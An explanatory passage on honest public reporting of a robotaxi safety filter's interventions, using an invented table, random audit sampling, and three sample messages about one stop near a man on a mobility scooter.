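A public report can show how often a type of decision happens and whether it is becoming more common. In this invented example, a taxi company drove 100,000 miles in spring and 200,000 in summer, and it counts interventions by reason:

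| Reason for the intervention | Spring | Spring, per 1,000 miles | Summer | Summer, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted hazard | 400 | 4.0 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar situation | 100 | 1.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Doubt about someone's intentions | 200 | 2.0 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Total | 700 | 7.0 | 1,200 | 6.0 |

The company could announce that interventions per mile had fallen by 14%, and a critic could say that the number of interventions had risen by 71%. Both statements would be true, but neither would mention that the rate of stops in unfamiliar situations had doubled.

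Even the full table could mislead. A company can reduce its interventions by loosening the filter's tolerance without making the taxis any safer, so the report should include the settings and any changes to them. It should also give the size of each correction. Judged only by time spent intervening, the smooth filter at Princeton would look worse than the abrupt one, though it was at least as safe and drivers preferred it. Finally, the report should list collisions and near misses in which the filter did not intervene, because a filter that misses hazards can also have a low intervention count.

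Selective disclosure is harder to detect when a company publishes individual cases. A company with 1,200 interventions could release videos of the 20 most impressive stops, each with a faithful explanation, and still give a false picture of the rest. An outside body could instead choose the cases at random. If it checked the stated reasons for 50 such cases and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of all the stated reasons were wrong. The check could also include a category for unexplained stops, because a company that must give a reason for every stop will probably guess some of the reasons.

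### One stop in three versions

For the taxi that stopped near the man on the scooter, the passenger could hear "Stopping for someone at the kerb" as the brakes engage. Once the taxi is stationary, a second message could answer the question she is most likely to have:

> The car braked hard because it detected too late that it couldn't predict what a person on a mobility scooter would do. It hadn't predicted a collision. If you'd like to get out or speak to someone, you can press the button beside you.

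The man would first see the taxi slow down and the word "Waiting" on its display. If he contacts the company afterwards, he should get a fuller answer:

> The taxi was going to drive past you at 20 mph. A separate safety system stopped it because the software could not reliably predict which way you would move. You did nothing wrong. The software may not have had enough training with people on scooters, and we are checking that.

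The company should not tell him that he was never in danger. The filter intervened because the predictions were unreliable, so the company cannot use them to support that claim.

In the public report, the stop is one of the 400 in unfamiliar situations:

> Our taxis' safety filter intervened 6.0 times per 1,000 miles this summer, down from 7.0 in spring. Interventions in unfamiliar situations doubled, from 1.0 to 2.0 per 1,000 miles. Of these 400 interventions, 90 involved people using wheelchairs or mobility scooters. We did not change the filter's settings.

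All three versions depend on the same entry in the decision record. If engineers have not confirmed that the unfamiliar situation triggered the filter, the company should tell the passenger and the man only, "The safety system stopped the taxi, and we don't yet know why." It should count the stop as unexplained in the public report.
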